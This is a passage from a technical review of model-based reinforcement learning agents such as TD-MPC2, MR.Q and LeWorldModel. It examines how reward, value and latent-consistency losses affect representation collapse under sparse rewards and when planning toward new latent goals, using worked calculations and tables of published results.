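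This is good evidence that training on reward and value does not produce a model that works for all policies. The planning test was harsh, though, because it replaced MuZero's value network with random play inside the model, up to 128 steps ahead in the landing task, when training had covered only ten. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead and then uses its value estimate. It also has a consistency loss, and He and colleagues caution against applying their results to agents with such additional losses. They suspect that a richer training signal might help a model generalise when data is limited. Still, TD-MPC2's poor results after training on fixed expert recordings, mentioned earlier, look like the same problem of a planner choosing actions unlike those in the data.

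Missing information in the latent state may not be the main thing that limits MuZero. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues trained a version of MuZero that also reconstructed its observations. This made the model slightly more accurate but changed the agent's behavior little. Reconstruction preserves far more detail than reward and value prediction do, so a larger change in behavior would have been likely if missing information had been limiting MuZero.

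### An encoder without value gradients

If value prediction adds no distinctions at zero loss, and its targets are unreliable early on, an encoder might do better without it. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent with such an encoder, MR.Q. The encoder learns to predict the reward, the next latent state and whether the episode has ended, over a short sequence of predicted steps. The value network and policy train on the latent states, but their gradients do not reach the encoder. MR.Q does not plan. The argument for blocking value gradients is that value targets keep shifting, whereas rewards and transitions come directly from the environment.

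Fujimoto and colleagues support this design with a bound on the error of a linear value function. The error is at most a constant times the errors in predicted rewards and next latent states, divided by 1 − γ. Features that predict both perfectly are therefore enough to predict value too. MR.Q relaxes the assumptions and uses a nonlinear value network, so the bound serves mainly as motivation for its design.

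MR.Q used one set of hyperparameters on 118 tasks. It had the highest average score of the agents tested, including TD-MPC2, on 28 control tasks, whether the input was numerical measurements or camera images. It came slightly behind the best agent on five other locomotion tasks. On Atari it scored below DreamerV3, which has about 40 times as many parameters. MR.Q trained its encoder without value gradients, so they are not necessary for good performance on these benchmarks. The agent from *Simplified Temporal Consistency Reinforcement Learning* also trained its encoder without them.

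Fujimoto and colleagues then changed parts of MR.Q, with five runs per task. The table shows the average change in score.

| Change to MR.Q | Locomotion (relative to a baseline agent, TD3) | Control from measurements (out of 1,000) | Control from images (out of 1,000) | Atari (relative to human performance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value loss alone trains the encoder | −0.56 | −190 | −70 | −0.78 |
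| Value targets with one observed reward instead of several | −0.33 | −40 | −30 | −0.70 |
| Next state and action encoded together as the prediction target | −0.10 | −150 | −50 | −0.38 |
| The same target, but from the current encoder and with gradients through it | −0.53 | −350 | −150 | −0.86 |

The first row shows that value prediction is a poor replacement for reward and latent prediction. No version of MR.Q trained the encoder on all of these losses together, so the row doesn't show whether adding value gradients to the other losses would help. The second row supports using targets that include several real rewards, though in MR.Q those targets affect only the value network and the policy.

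The last two rows may help explain why Gelada and colleagues saw their encoder collapse on Atari when they trained it only on reward and latent prediction. According to Ni and colleagues, that agent let gradients pass through the prediction target, while MR.Q uses a separate target encoder. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed the separate target encoder, the loss in score on control tasks with measurements grew from 150 to 350 points. They didn't measure the spread of the latent states, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the encoder collapsed.

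Ni and colleagues found evidence in favour of value gradients on the 20 navigation puzzles where they measured rank. They compared an encoder trained on value and consistency with one trained on reward and consistency, which they kept fixed while the value network learned. Learning was much faster with the encoder that received value gradients. These puzzles give a reward only on success, often many steps away, which is where value prediction should help most. MR.Q's benchmarks mostly give more frequent rewards, which may explain the different results. But Ni and colleagues replaced reward prediction with value prediction rather than using both, so the benefit of combining reward, value and consistency losses, as TD-MPC2 does, is untested in both papers. Letting the value gradient into MR.Q's encoder, with everything else unchanged, would test it directly.

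## What happens when reward is sparse or absent

Reward and value prediction can keep the representations of different situations distinct only if the recorded rewards differ somewhere. They seldom differ when the reward is sparse, meaning zero or constant in almost all transitions. Suppose a robot arm receives a reward of 1 at every step while a cup stands on a mark, and 0 otherwise. Its replay buffer may contain a few rewards of 1, or none if the cup has never reached the mark. If the designer forgot to connect the reward signal, the buffer will never contain any.

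| | Recorded rewards | Does the task need distinct latent states? | Can a constant encoder minimise all three losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare reward | Almost all 0, a few 1 | Yes | No |
| Undiscovered reward | All 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Constant reward | All the same, whatever the agent does | No | Yes |

Let k be the reward in every recorded transition. A constant encoder already allows a consistency loss of zero, and the reward network makes no error if it outputs k everywhere. The value network needs a single number Q that satisfies

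Q = k + γQ, so Q = k / (1 − γ).

If the constant reward k is 0, Q = 0 fits exactly, because 0 = 0 + γ × 0. If the agent loses 1 point at every step until it succeeds, and it has never succeeded, k is −1. With γ = 0.99, Q = −100 then fits exactly.

A constant reward and an undiscovered one can produce identical recordings, so no loss computed from those recordings can distinguish the two cases. Collapse has different consequences in each. If the reward is constant, all situations are bisimilar, so a collapsed encoder loses nothing that affects the reward, though it would still be useless for a goal specified in latent space. If the reward exists but the agent hasn't found it, collapse removes distinctions that the agent will need once it finds the reward.

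The end of an episode could provide another signal, and MR.Q predicts it. But Hansen and colleagues test TD-MPC2 on tasks where episodes have a fixed length and the agent can't end them early.

### Before the first reward

TD-MPC's reward and value networks start out predicting 0 everywhere, so they pass no gradient to the encoder in the first update. If every recorded reward is 0, those predictions already match their targets, so neither network changes and the encoder still gets no gradient from them. TD-MPC therefore trains its encoder on latent consistency alone until it records a nonzero reward.

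An agent whose last layers start with random weights behaves a little differently. Its first reward predictions vary with the latent state, and this variation is all error, because the targets are equal. The reward loss falls as the predictions become more alike, so reducing it doesn't require the encoder to separate any situations. The value network may separate some by accident, because its targets include its own random estimates. These fade slowly: if the agent repeatedly replaced every value with its target, with γ = 0.99, the largest estimate could take 69 rounds to halve. Until they fade, the estimates might act like the random targets in Yu and colleagues' counting experiment, which kept images apart but not according to the number of objects.

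TD-MPC's target encoder makes collapse less likely before the agent finds its first reward, but it guarantees that latent states stay distinct only under conditions that real training does not meet. The closest evidence comes from the simulated cheetah experiment, in which latent states collapsed when the reward gradient no longer reached the encoder. That agent still received rewards and learned from them, so its training data differed from that of an agent that has found no reward. Collapse before the first reward is a real possibility for TD-MPC, but the cheetah result does not show that it usually happens.

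In many tasks, the agent never has to train without reward. TD-MPC collects 5,000 steps of random actions before it starts training, and TD-MPC2 collects 1,000 steps or five episodes' worth of decisions, whichever is more. If any of these actions earns a reward, the reward loss can train the encoder almost from the beginning.

### How weak a rare reward is

A single recorded reward is enough to make complete collapse costly, but the cost may be tiny. To calculate it, treat the reward as a yes/no label and let p be the share of transitions that have one. If the encoder ignores the state, the best R can do is to predict a reward with probability p every time. Its average cross-entropy is then

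H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. An encoder that separates rewarded from unrewarded transitions can remove this loss completely, so H(p) is the whole penalty for ignoring the state. The same holds for TD-MPC2's bins, provided the targets for the two rewards have no bin in common. For TD-MPC's squared error, the penalty is p(1 − p).

| Share of transitions with a reward | Cross-entropy penalty (nats) | After TD-MPC2's weight of 0.1 | Squared error after TD-MPC's weight of 0.5 |
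|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.693 | 0.069 | 0.125 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.325 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.056 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0079 | 0.00079 | 0.00050 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.00010 | 0.00005 |

When the share of rewarded transitions falls from one in two to one in 1,000, the cross-entropy penalty becomes 88 times smaller and the squared-error penalty 250 times smaller. TD-MPC2's switch from squared error to cross-entropy therefore also makes it somewhat less sensitive to how rare rewards are.

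A penalty of 0.00079 is small next to the latent consistency loss. If the code averages the squared errors over the 512 latent numbers, an error of about 0.006 in each number adds the same amount to the loss. If it sums them, an error of 0.0003 in each number does. An encoder could therefore lower its total loss by merging rewarded and unrewarded situations, if doing so makes the latents slightly easier to predict.

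The reward signal also arrives unevenly, which the average does not show. Each TD-MPC2 update trains on 256 segments of three steps, or 768 transitions. If one transition in 1,000 has a reward, between 46% and 77% of these batches contain no reward, depending on how closely the rewards cluster. When a rewarded transition does appear, and R has been predicting a probability of 0.001, the loss on that transition is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9 nats. The encoder therefore gets an occasional strong signal from reward, with many updates in between where only consistency and value can favour separation.

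TD-MPC reduces this problem by drawing segments with large value errors more often. With its settings, a segment with ten times the error is about four times as likely to be drawn. TD-MPC2 draws all segments with equal probability. Hansen and colleagues report that this simplification did not significantly change their results, but they do not report its effect on sparse-reward tasks separately.

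Rewards can also become common as the agent improves. The robot arm earns 1 at every step while the cup stands on the mark, so an agent that gets the cup there halfway through each episode earns a reward on half of its new steps. The penalty for ignoring the state is then close to its maximum. Reward prediction may therefore protect only weakly against collapse after the first success, but this protection can become strong if the agent can repeat that success.

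### How far value spreads the signal

Value prediction extends the influence of a reward to the steps that lead up to it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps ahead contributes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, to the current value. TD-MPC2 uses γ = 0.95 in tasks with episodes of 100 decisions, so the same reward contributes only about 0.08 from 50 steps ahead.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every thousandth step and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. If it predicts the same reward at every step, the mean squared error is 0.001. If it predicts the same value at every step, the mean squared error is 0.040, because the true values range from almost 0 to 1. The value error is 40 times the reward error, and still eight times as large after both are multiplied by TD-MPC's loss weights.

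This calculation assumes accurate value targets, but the targets include the value network's own estimate, which is the same for every state once the encoder collapses. If we ignore differences between actions, that estimate settles at 0.1, the solution to Q = 0.001 + 0.99Q. The target is then 0 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 for an unrewarded step and 1.099 for a rewarded one. A step just before the reward has the same target as one 900 steps away. Because the targets differ only by the immediate reward, the value penalty falls from 0.040 back to 0.001.

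Value prediction therefore greatly helps an encoder that has already begun to separate situations near the reward, but does little to make it begin separating them. With TD-MPC's loss weights, a fully collapsed encoder incurs a combined reward and value penalty of only about 0.0006.

### Can merging keep a reward out of reach?

Collapse and missing reward plausibly reinforce each other. If all situations have the same latent state, the planner can't distinguish better actions from worse ones, so the agent doesn't find the reward, and without the reward nothing separates the latent states.

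When the agent has not yet found any reward, the encoder matters less than this argument implies. Every recorded reward is 0, so R and Q learn to predict 0 for every latent state, even with a perfect encoder. TD-MPC's planner then scores all 512 of its random action sequences as 0 and keeps an arbitrary 64. These are about as varied as the full set, so the agent acts almost at random whether or not its encoder has collapsed. Collapse would directly slow the search for reward only if the agent used its latent states to decide what to explore.

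The loop is more plausible after the first reward. Suppose the cup lands on the mark once by accident, but the encoder gives most cup positions nearly the same latent state. The planner can't predict which pushes will bring the cup back to the mark, so the next success also depends on luck. The reward stays rare, so the penalty for merging positions stays small and training changes the encoder little. An agent with distinct latent states could learn from the same accident which situations led to the reward, and reach it again.

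This is an argument, not an experimental result. The loop need not be permanent, because the agent may reach more rewards by chance, and the large updates from rewarded transitions may be enough to separate a few latent states. Value prediction can then spread the distinction back to earlier states. Whether merging traps the agent or only delays it depends on how often the agent finds another reward by chance and how quickly the consistency loss merges the states again between rewards.

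The planner can also make exploration worse, independently of collapse. It keeps the 64 highest-scoring action sequences, however small the differences between their scores. Once R and Q no longer predict exactly 0, errors of a millionth can determine which sequences it keeps, and the agent may repeat one arbitrary movement instead of trying many. TD-MPC sets a minimum for the random variation in its actions, but lowers it from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first 25,000 decisions.

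On three tasks with a simulated humanoid, Hansen and colleagues found that the variation in planned actions shrank as the agent learned, and shrank more slowly on harder tasks. They take this as a sign that the planner balances exploring with using what it has learned. But the humanoid tasks give frequent rewards, so the result is only weak evidence about how the planner explores when nearly every reward is 0.

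### Results on sparse tasks

TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 often do well on tasks with sparse rewards. The TD-MPC paper includes 15 control tasks with numerical measurements, six of which have sparse rewards. TD-MPC matched or beat the alternatives on most of the 15. For TD-MPC2, Hansen and colleagues use 39 tasks from the same benchmark suite and mark ten as sparse. They plot a learning curve for each task, averaged over three runs, but do not list final scores.

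The TD-MPC paper reports results for three of these sparse tasks with camera images as input. The table shows the average return after 100,000 steps, out of a maximum of 1,000, and includes a frequently rewarded task for comparison. DrQ is an agent without a world model that trains its encoder through its value function and randomly shifts the training images.

| Task | TD-MPC | EfficientZero | MuZero | Dreamer | DrQ |
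|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup Catch (sparse) | 933 | 942 | 542 | 246 | 913 |
| Reacher Easy (sparse) | 628 | 952 | 493 | 314 | 601 |
| Finger Spin (sparse) | 943 | – | – | 341 | 901 |
| Cartpole Swingup (not sparse) | 770 | 813 | 219 | 326 | 759 |

In Cup Catch, the agent earns 1 at each step while a ball is in a cup. An agent with a return of 933 kept the ball there for about 93% of the episode, which it could hardly have done with a constant encoder. At that point, reward was no longer rare in new data. These tasks therefore test whether an agent can get through a short period with few rewards, and it seems to find the reward soon enough through random movements.

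EfficientZero, which adds a latent consistency loss to MuZero, did much better than MuZero on both sparse tasks with scores in the table. The gain was even larger on Cartpole Swingup, where rewards are not rare, so these scores don't show that consistency is especially useful when rewards are sparse. EfficientZero also trained for 20,000 more updates before its evaluation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the consistency loss. DrQ came close to TD-MPC on all three sparse tasks without latent prediction, while Dreamer did poorly despite its decoder.

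TD-MPC's clearest weakness was on Finger Turn Hard, in which a two-jointed finger has to turn a hinged object until its tip reaches a small target. TD-MPC solved the task within a million steps, but it needed more experience than SAC, a model-free agent trained to keep its actions varied, and LOOP, which adds planning to SAC. Hansen and colleagues call it a hard exploration task and suggest using better exploration strategies.

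The explanation is reasonable, but the comparison does not establish it, because LOOP both explores differently from TD-MPC and predicts the measurements directly instead of a learned latent state. Its advantage could come from finding the reward sooner or from keeping distinctions that TD-MPC's encoder lost.

### Two failures with the same curve

A return near zero can mean that the agent never found the reward, or that it found the reward but its latent states merged situations it needed to tell apart to reach it again. If the replay buffer contains no reward, the agent has failed to explore, whether or not its latent states have collapsed. If the buffer contains rewards, a researcher can test whether a simple classifier can pick out the rewarded situations from the latent states. Accuracy no better than chance suggests that the latent states have lost the distinctions, while success points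 to a problem with the dynamics model, the value estimates or the planner.

An agent can fail on sparse-reward tasks even with a perfect model of its environment. Hansen and colleagues tested a planner that used the true simulator, so it had no encoder to collapse and no prediction errors. It planned ten steps ahead without a value function. The planner did well on many walking tasks but tended to fail when rewards were sparse, because no reward lay within ten steps. Failure on a sparse-reward task is therefore weak evidence of a poor latent state.

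The same caution applies to claims about the consistency loss. Hansen, Lin and colleagues (2022) write in *MODEM* that researchers have found that latent consistency speeds up learning in tasks with sparse rewards, and they cite the TD-MPC paper. The text of that paper reports only that latent consistency gave the most consistent results across 15 tasks. The paper also plots a separate curve for each task, and since it shares several authors with *MODEM*, the claim may be their own reading of those curves. Even if the claim is right, faster learning could come from a more accurate dynamics model or from better separated latent states.

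### What a few demonstrations change

MoDem, the agent that *MODEM* introduces, starts from the assumption that exploration is the main obstacle. It gives TD-MPC five successful demonstrations of each task and trains in three phases:

1. The encoder and the policy learn to imitate the actions in the demonstrations.
2. The imitating policy, with some noise added, collects a small dataset. The agent trains its world model and value function on this dataset and the demonstrations.
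3. The agent plans and learns as usual, but continues to draw a fixed or slowly falling share of its training data from the demonstrations.

Hansen and colleagues tested MoDem on 18 manipulation tasks in which the agent earned 1 per step while the task was solved and 0 otherwise. After 100,000 interactions, its average success rate on three tasks with a simulated hand was 53%, while none of the other methods achieved more than trivial success. It also solved all 15 tasks with a robot arm. Measured in percentage points, its success rate was 38 to 50 points above strong alternatives. (The paper also gives a relative improvement, but its abstract puts this at 160–250% and its conclusion at 250–350%.)

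Adding the demonstrations to TD-MPC's replay buffer without the other changes had little effect. One possible explanation is that rewards were still too rare in the training data. Suppose each demonstration lasts 100 decisions, a tenth of them have a reward, and the agent finds no rewards itself. After 100,000 interactions, the five demonstrations make up about 0.5% of the buffer, so one transition in 2,000 has a reward. The calculated penalty for ignoring the state is then 0.0043 nats. If 25% of the training data comes from demonstrations, the penalty rises to 0.117, and at 75% it is 0.266. Repeating the demonstrations therefore makes reward prediction a much stronger protection against collapse, in addition to anything they teach the policy about where to go.

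Several of MoDem's experiments nevertheless suggest that exploration is the main explanation. The agent still learned the hand tasks with a single demonstration. Changing the number of episodes in the second phase made little difference, but collecting them with the imitating policy instead of a random one mattered a great deal. The imitating policy seldom succeeded, so it probably helped mainly by reaching useful situations, such as those with the hand close to the door handle. Lowering the share of demonstrations from 75% to 25% during training, instead of keeping it at 25% throughout, also mattered less, although by the calculation above it would at first have more than doubled the penalty.

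Another test replaced MoDem's image encoder with a frozen copy of R3M, a network pretrained on other images. Training could not make these visual features collapse, although later layers could still give different situations the same representation. If collapse of the visual features had been limiting MoDem, the frozen encoder should have helped, but the agent learned more slowly with it. This is fairly good evidence that MoDem's visual features had not collapsed. However, MoDem had demonstrations with rewards, and in its first phase the encoder also learned from the actions in them. The same test on TD-MPC without demonstrations would be more informative about an encoder that has seen no reward.

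Hansen and colleagues also compared TD-MPC with two other world models, including Dreamer-V2, which has a decoder, on 21 robot arm tasks. All three performed very similarly over the first 100,000 interactions. They conclude that exploration limited all three more than any difference between the methods did. The rewards in this comparison reflected partial progress, so they gave TD-MPC's encoder a stronger training signal than the sparse versions do. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that a decoder would help when almost every reward is 0.

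### Latent prediction without a world model to plan with

If sparse rewards do weaken the encoder, an additional prediction loss should also help agents that do not plan. Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025) introduce such an agent, REPPO, in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*. It learns a value function from data that its current policy has just collected, and the network that predicts value also trains on an auxiliary loss whose target is the next state. The researchers add this loss because, according to earlier work they cite, value learning may fail to produce meaningful representations without a reward signal.

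In Voelcker and colleagues' experiments on robot tasks, some with sparse rewards, the auxiliary loss had only a small effect, while the form of the value loss and the normalisation of the network mattered much more. The auxiliary loss became more useful when each update used fewer samples. They do not say why, but rare rewards could be part of the reason. If one transition in 1,000 has a reward, a batch of 100,000 transitions contains about 100 of them, and a batch of 500 often contains none.

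This fits the idea that latent prediction matters most when reward and value provide little information, but the evidence is indirect. REPPO discards old data after each round of learning, whereas TD-MPC2 can train repeatedly on a rare success while it stays in the buffer. The results also report only the agent's performance, so they do not show whether the auxiliary loss kept the representations of different situations distinct or improved learning in some other way.

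## Pursuing a goal that the training reward did not describe

Even an agent trained with frequent, informative rewards may lack the information it needs for a new goal. A robot arm that has learned to push a cup to a mark may fail to turn the cup to match a picture in which its printed side faces the camera, because the reward never depended on which way the cup faced.

### What planning towards a latent goal requires

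The goal must have a latent state g that no situation outside the goal shares, and the distance to g must fall as the agent actually gets closer to the goal. The dynamics model must also be accurate for the actions that lead there. Reward, value and consistency losses ensure only part of this.

| Requirement | What the losses secure | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The goal has its own latent state | Reward and consistency separate it from situations with different present or later rewards | Differences that never affect the training reward |
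| A smaller distance means progress | Nothing directly | How far apart any two latent states lie |
| The dynamics model is accurate on the way | Consistency trains it on recorded situations and actions | Situations and actions that the old task gave the agent no reason to try |

Value prediction can strengthen distinctions during training, but only those that matter to the old reward.

To see why the losses do not fix distances, take a model that predicts everything perfectly. Let h be any function that moves latent states around without merging them, so that it has an inverse h⁻¹. Now replace the networks with

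E′(o) = h(E(o)), d′(z, a) = h(d(h⁻¹(z), a)), R′(z, a) = R(h⁻¹(z), a),

and change Q in the same way as R. The new model predicts the same rewards and values, and its consistency loss is still zero, but its distances can be completely different.

In the room with five positions, for example, an encoder could represent positions 0 to 4 by the numbers 0, 3, 1, 4 and 2. If the goal is position 4, then g = 2, and an agent at position 2 has a squared distance of (1 − 2)² = 1. A step to the right brings the agent closer to the goal in the room but raises the squared distance to (4 − 2)² = 4. A planner that looks only one step ahead would never take that step, but one that looks two steps ahead would find the goal, where the distance is zero.

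Real networks seldom scramble positions like this, because they usually give similar outputs for similar inputs. The consistency loss may help too. In the linear model of Tang and colleagues, training tends to favour features that change slowly, so situations one step apart often have similar latent states. But situations many steps apart can also have similar latent states.

The distance matters more when the planner looks only a few steps ahead. TD-MPC2 plans three steps and normally relies on Q for everything after them, but Q predicts the old reward and cannot guide the agent to a new goal. If the goal is 100 steps away, only the distance to g can indicate which three steps lead in the right direction. LeWorldModel, which plans without rewards, is less exposed to this problem in its usual tests because Maes and colleagues have it plan 25 steps ahead and take the goal image from the same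 recording, 25 steps after the starting point.

The dynamics model depends on the old reward because that reward influences which data the arm collects. As the arm gets better at pushing the cup to the mark, its replay buffer fills with recordings of that movement and contains few in which the cup turns. The model can then be accurate for the old task but poor for the new one, even though the physics is the same.

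### The switch room with a new goal

Suppose an agent in the switch room trained on a reward that depended only on position. As shown earlier, its encoder may then give "switch on" and "switch off" the same latent state at each position. While the agent is at position 0 with the switch off, someone shows it a picture of position 4 with the switch on.

1. The goal picture encodes to z₄, the latent state of position 4 with either switch setting.
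2. The planner finds that four moves to the right lead to z₄, at distance 0.
3. The agent makes these moves, and every prediction of the dynamics model comes true.
4. The agent now observes position 4 with the switch off, which also encodes to z₄. The distance is 0, so the controller stops and counts the goal as reached.

A plan that includes toggling also ends at distance 0, so the planner does not prefer it. An agent that starts at position 4 with the switch off does nothing. More training on the same reward may not help, because all three losses can already be at their minimum.

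If the switch starts "on" in half the trials, an agent that never toggles it succeeds half the time. A researcher could mistake this for an unreliable planner, when the agent is actually ignoring half the goal. To detect the failure, the researcher has to check the switch itself, because the latent distance is 0 at the end of every trial.

A goal can be treated as the set of situations that count as success. The agent can recognise success from its latent state only if the encoder does not merge any situation inside the set with one outside it. The ten situations form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets, but the five merged groups form only 2⁵ = 32, so the encoder can serve only 32 of the 1,024 goals. These include "be at position 2" but no goal that depends on the switch. If the original reward had required position 4 with the switch on, all ten situations would have had different latent states, and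 the agent could have recognised success at any of the 1,024 goals, although it had received a reward for only one.

An encoder trained on position alone may still encode the switch setting, since the losses allow the two settings to be merged but do not require it. The distance between the settings in latent space then matters. Suppose neighbouring positions are 1 apart and the two switch settings are 0.01 apart. At position 4 with the switch off, the squared distance to the goal is 0.0001. A controller that stops when the squared distance is below 0.001 would stop there, with the switch still off. Without such a threshold, the planner could still choose to toggle the switch, but prediction errors of about 0.01 could hide the benefit.

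### A correct goal that the encoder loses

A wrongly specified reward can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the designer wants the agent at position 4 with the switch on, but writes a reward only for reaching position 4. The agent goes there and leaves the switch off. Hansen and colleagues' TD-MPC2 paper lists wrongly specified rewards among the risks of such agents, because their consequences can be hard to anticipate.

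With the latent goal, the designer asked for the right thing, since the picture shows the switch on, but the encoder loses that information. This differs from a wrongly specified reward, where the designer asked for the wrong thing. The old reward may also have described the old task perfectly.

The two faults have different remedies. A designer can rewrite a wrong reward, and if the encoder already separates the switch settings, the agent can keep its encoder and learn new reward and value predictions. If the encoder merges the settings, it needs training with a loss that separates them. Choosing another picture of the same goal does not help, because every picture of position 4 encodes to z₄. To find out which fault is present, a researcher can encode two observations that differ only in the switch and compare the distance between their encodings with the distance between the encodings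 of neighbouring positions.

### Removing the safeguard from a reward-free model

An appendix to *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* shows how badly latent goals can fail when no loss keeps latent states apart. LeWorldModel is normally trained with a latent prediction loss and a regulariser, an additional loss that spreads out the latent states. The researchers compared models with and without this regulariser on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block (PushT), moving between two rooms (TwoRoom), moving a jointed arm (Reacher) and moving a cube (Cube).

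Without the regulariser, the mean squared prediction error fell more than 10,000-fold, to about 0.000002, but planning success fell on every task.

| Task | Success with the regulariser | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 92% | 2% |
| TwoRoom | 88% | 40% |
| Reacher | 55.6% | 18% |
| Cube | 74% | 48% |

The appendix gives these percentages without naming the tasks. The table is based on the assumption that they follow the task order used elsewhere in the paper, which fits the model's success rates in later tests.

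Most models attempted 50 episodes with a single random seed, but the Reacher model with the regulariser had a later evaluation with five seeds. The researchers therefore treat the comparison as an illustration, not a controlled experiment. Chance in the choice of episodes is unlikely to explain the drops, since even the smallest, on Cube, was from 37 successes out of 50 to 24. Differences between training runs are a more serious uncertainty, because the comparison seems to use only one trained model of each kind per task.

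The fall in prediction error alone does not prove that the encoder lost information. If a model divided all its latent states by 100, the squared error would fall 10,000-fold, but the planner would still rank action sequences in the same order. The drop in planning success suggests that these models did more than shrink their latent space.

Models with collapsed latent states still succeeded in 40% and 48% of episodes on two tasks. Perhaps some goals were so close to the start that almost any movement reached them, or perhaps small differences between latent states still carried useful information. Comparing these models with a random agent would help distinguish these explanations.

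The experiment does not show that TD-MPC2 would fail in the same way, because LeWorldModel has no reward or value loss. Its prediction target also has no stop-gradient in the pseudo-code of Maes and colleagues, which makes collapse more likely.

### Bad distances and bad predictions

Models that have not collapsed also choose poor plans, and the main experiments in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* help locate the cause. For each of 64 starting situations per task, the researchers took 300 action sequences from the last round of LeWorldModel's search and ran them all in the simulator. They then ranked the sequences by distance to the goal, once using the predicted final latent state, as the planner does, and once using the encoding of the actual final observation.

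They compared both rankings with the real distance to the goal, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. On Reacher the correlation rose from 0.464 with predicted outcomes to 0.975 with real ones. The encoder and the distance computed from its encodings were therefore almost perfect for ranking plans, and most of the ranking error came from the dynamics model. On PushT the correlation rose from 0.193 to 0.631, so prediction errors caused much of the ranking error, but the distance was also imperfect. On Cube the correlation was near zero in both cases. Better predictions could not have helped there, because the ranking was wrong even when it was based on encodings of the real outcomes.

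Four other models had the same problem on Cube. Their latent distance could still be useful for the task, and LeWorldModel solved Cube in most episodes. The 300 sequences came from the end of a search, after several rounds of selection. A distance that cannot rank these remaining candidates may still have helped to reject worse ones earlier.

The experiments also show why the size of the prediction error is a poor guide to planning. The researchers split the error into a part common to all action sequences from the same start and a part that varies between them. Across the four other models and four tasks, the common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the smaller, varying part ranked the plans better than correcting only the larger one. A planner compares actions, so a large error that affects all of them similarly may not change which one it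 chooses. The latent consistency loss, however, counts all squared errors alike.

Reducing the errors in the varying part did not clearly solve the planning problem either. The researchers froze LeWorldModel's encoder and trained its dynamics model further with six objectives, in 72 runs. Some objectives improved predictions of how outcomes differ between actions, but the researchers could not confirm that this raised planning success more than ordinary further training did.

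These experiments do not include TD-MPC2. Running the same test on its latent states, with a goal unrelated to its training reward, would show whether the encoding, the distance measure or the dynamics model fails first.

### Comparisons with reward-free planners

Maes and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 on fixed recordings of expert behaviour and also tested three planners that learn without rewards. One is PLDM, which Sobal and colleagues proposed in 2025 for learning from reward-free recordings. All the models used the same recordings and planning settings. In each trial, the agent had 50 steps to reach a goal picture taken from 25 steps later in a recording.

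| Model | How the encoder learns | Success on Push-T | Success on Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Reward, value and consistency | 12% | 4% |
| PLDM | Latent prediction and several safeguards against collapse | 78% | 62% |
| LeWorldModel | Latent prediction and one safeguard against collapse | 94% | 72% |
| DINO-WM | Not at all: it stays fixed after training on other images | 92% | 86% |

This comparison is weaker evidence against using a reward-trained latent space for other goals than it first appears. Maes and colleagues describe TD-MPC2's planner as guided by predicted reward and value, while the other planners minimise the distance to the goal picture's latent state. The comparison therefore does not test distances in TD-MPC2's latent space or the effect of changing the reward.

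Maes and colleagues' explanation, that TD-MPC2 chose actions unlike those in the recordings, is more plausible. They support it with a two-dimensional plot of latent states, in which the expert's paths stay among the training data and TD-MPC2's paths soon drift away from it. Complete collapse could not produce such a plot, but lost distinctions between states could still have contributed. A direct test would keep TD-MPC2's encoder and dynamics model, replace reward and value with distance to a latent goal, and use data that covers the path to that goal.

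Training without a reward does not guarantee that a model can reach every goal a camera can capture. When Maes and colleagues took the starts and goals on Push-T from recordings of random actions instead of expert ones, success fell to 50.8% for both LeWorldModel and PLDM, and to 20% for DINO-WM. These models had no reward that could have made them ignore something the new goals needed, but the recordings they trained on still limited what they could do.

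They also had trouble with irrelevant detail. In the same setting with random recordings, changing the background colour reduced success to 6% for LeWorldModel and PLDM and to 10% for DINO-WM. Maes and colleagues suggest that LeWorldModel relied on the contrast between particular colours instead of the shapes in the task. An encoder trained on reward could in principle ignore the background, but Maes and colleagues did not test TD-MPC2 this way. Designers may therefore face a trade-off, because a reward that helps an encoder ignore background colour also allows it to ignore something that a later goal depends on.

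### From walking to running

Hansen and colleagues tested whether what TD-MPC learns for one task helps with another. In the TD-MPC paper, Hansen and colleagues first trained agents to walk with two simulated bodies, one with two legs and one with four. They then trained the same agents to run, with five runs for each version:

| What stayed fixed while the agent learned to run | Result |
|---|---|
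| Nothing | Learned considerably faster than an agent starting from random weights |
| The encoder | Learned almost as fast as with nothing fixed |
| The encoder and the dynamics model | Learned much more slowly than with nothing fixed |

Hansen and colleagues conclude that the encoder transfers well between tasks and that the dynamics model is more task-specific. The result with the frozen encoder is more informative than the one with nothing frozen, because a frozen encoder cannot relearn distinctions it has dropped and so must already represent what the agent needs.

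But running needs almost the same information as walking. Both rewards favour forward speed up to a target, and running has a higher target. The walking reward even distinguishes between two speeds above its target, because if the agent brakes, the slower body drops below the target and loses reward sooner. With the consistency loss, this difference requires different latent states for the two speeds. The encoder can therefore learn most of what running needs before the agent has received any reward for running.

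The test may also have been easy because the two-legged body provides only 24 measurements, and TD-MPC encodes them in 50 numbers. If the test used these measurements, as most experiments in the paper do, even an encoder with random weights might have preserved nearly all of the information. Hansen and colleagues did not compare TD-MPC with a frozen random encoder.

Learning may have been slower with a frozen dynamics model because an agent that has only walked has seen few of the fast movements that running involves, so its predictions for them are likely to be poor. In this case, training with the consistency loss did not produce a dynamics model accurate enough for learning to run, even though the body and the laws of motion stayed the same.

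Hansen and colleagues are cautious about the result. They suggest that similar tasks often have similar reward structures, and they expect general-purpose models to gain more than TD-MPC from unrelated tasks in the same environment.

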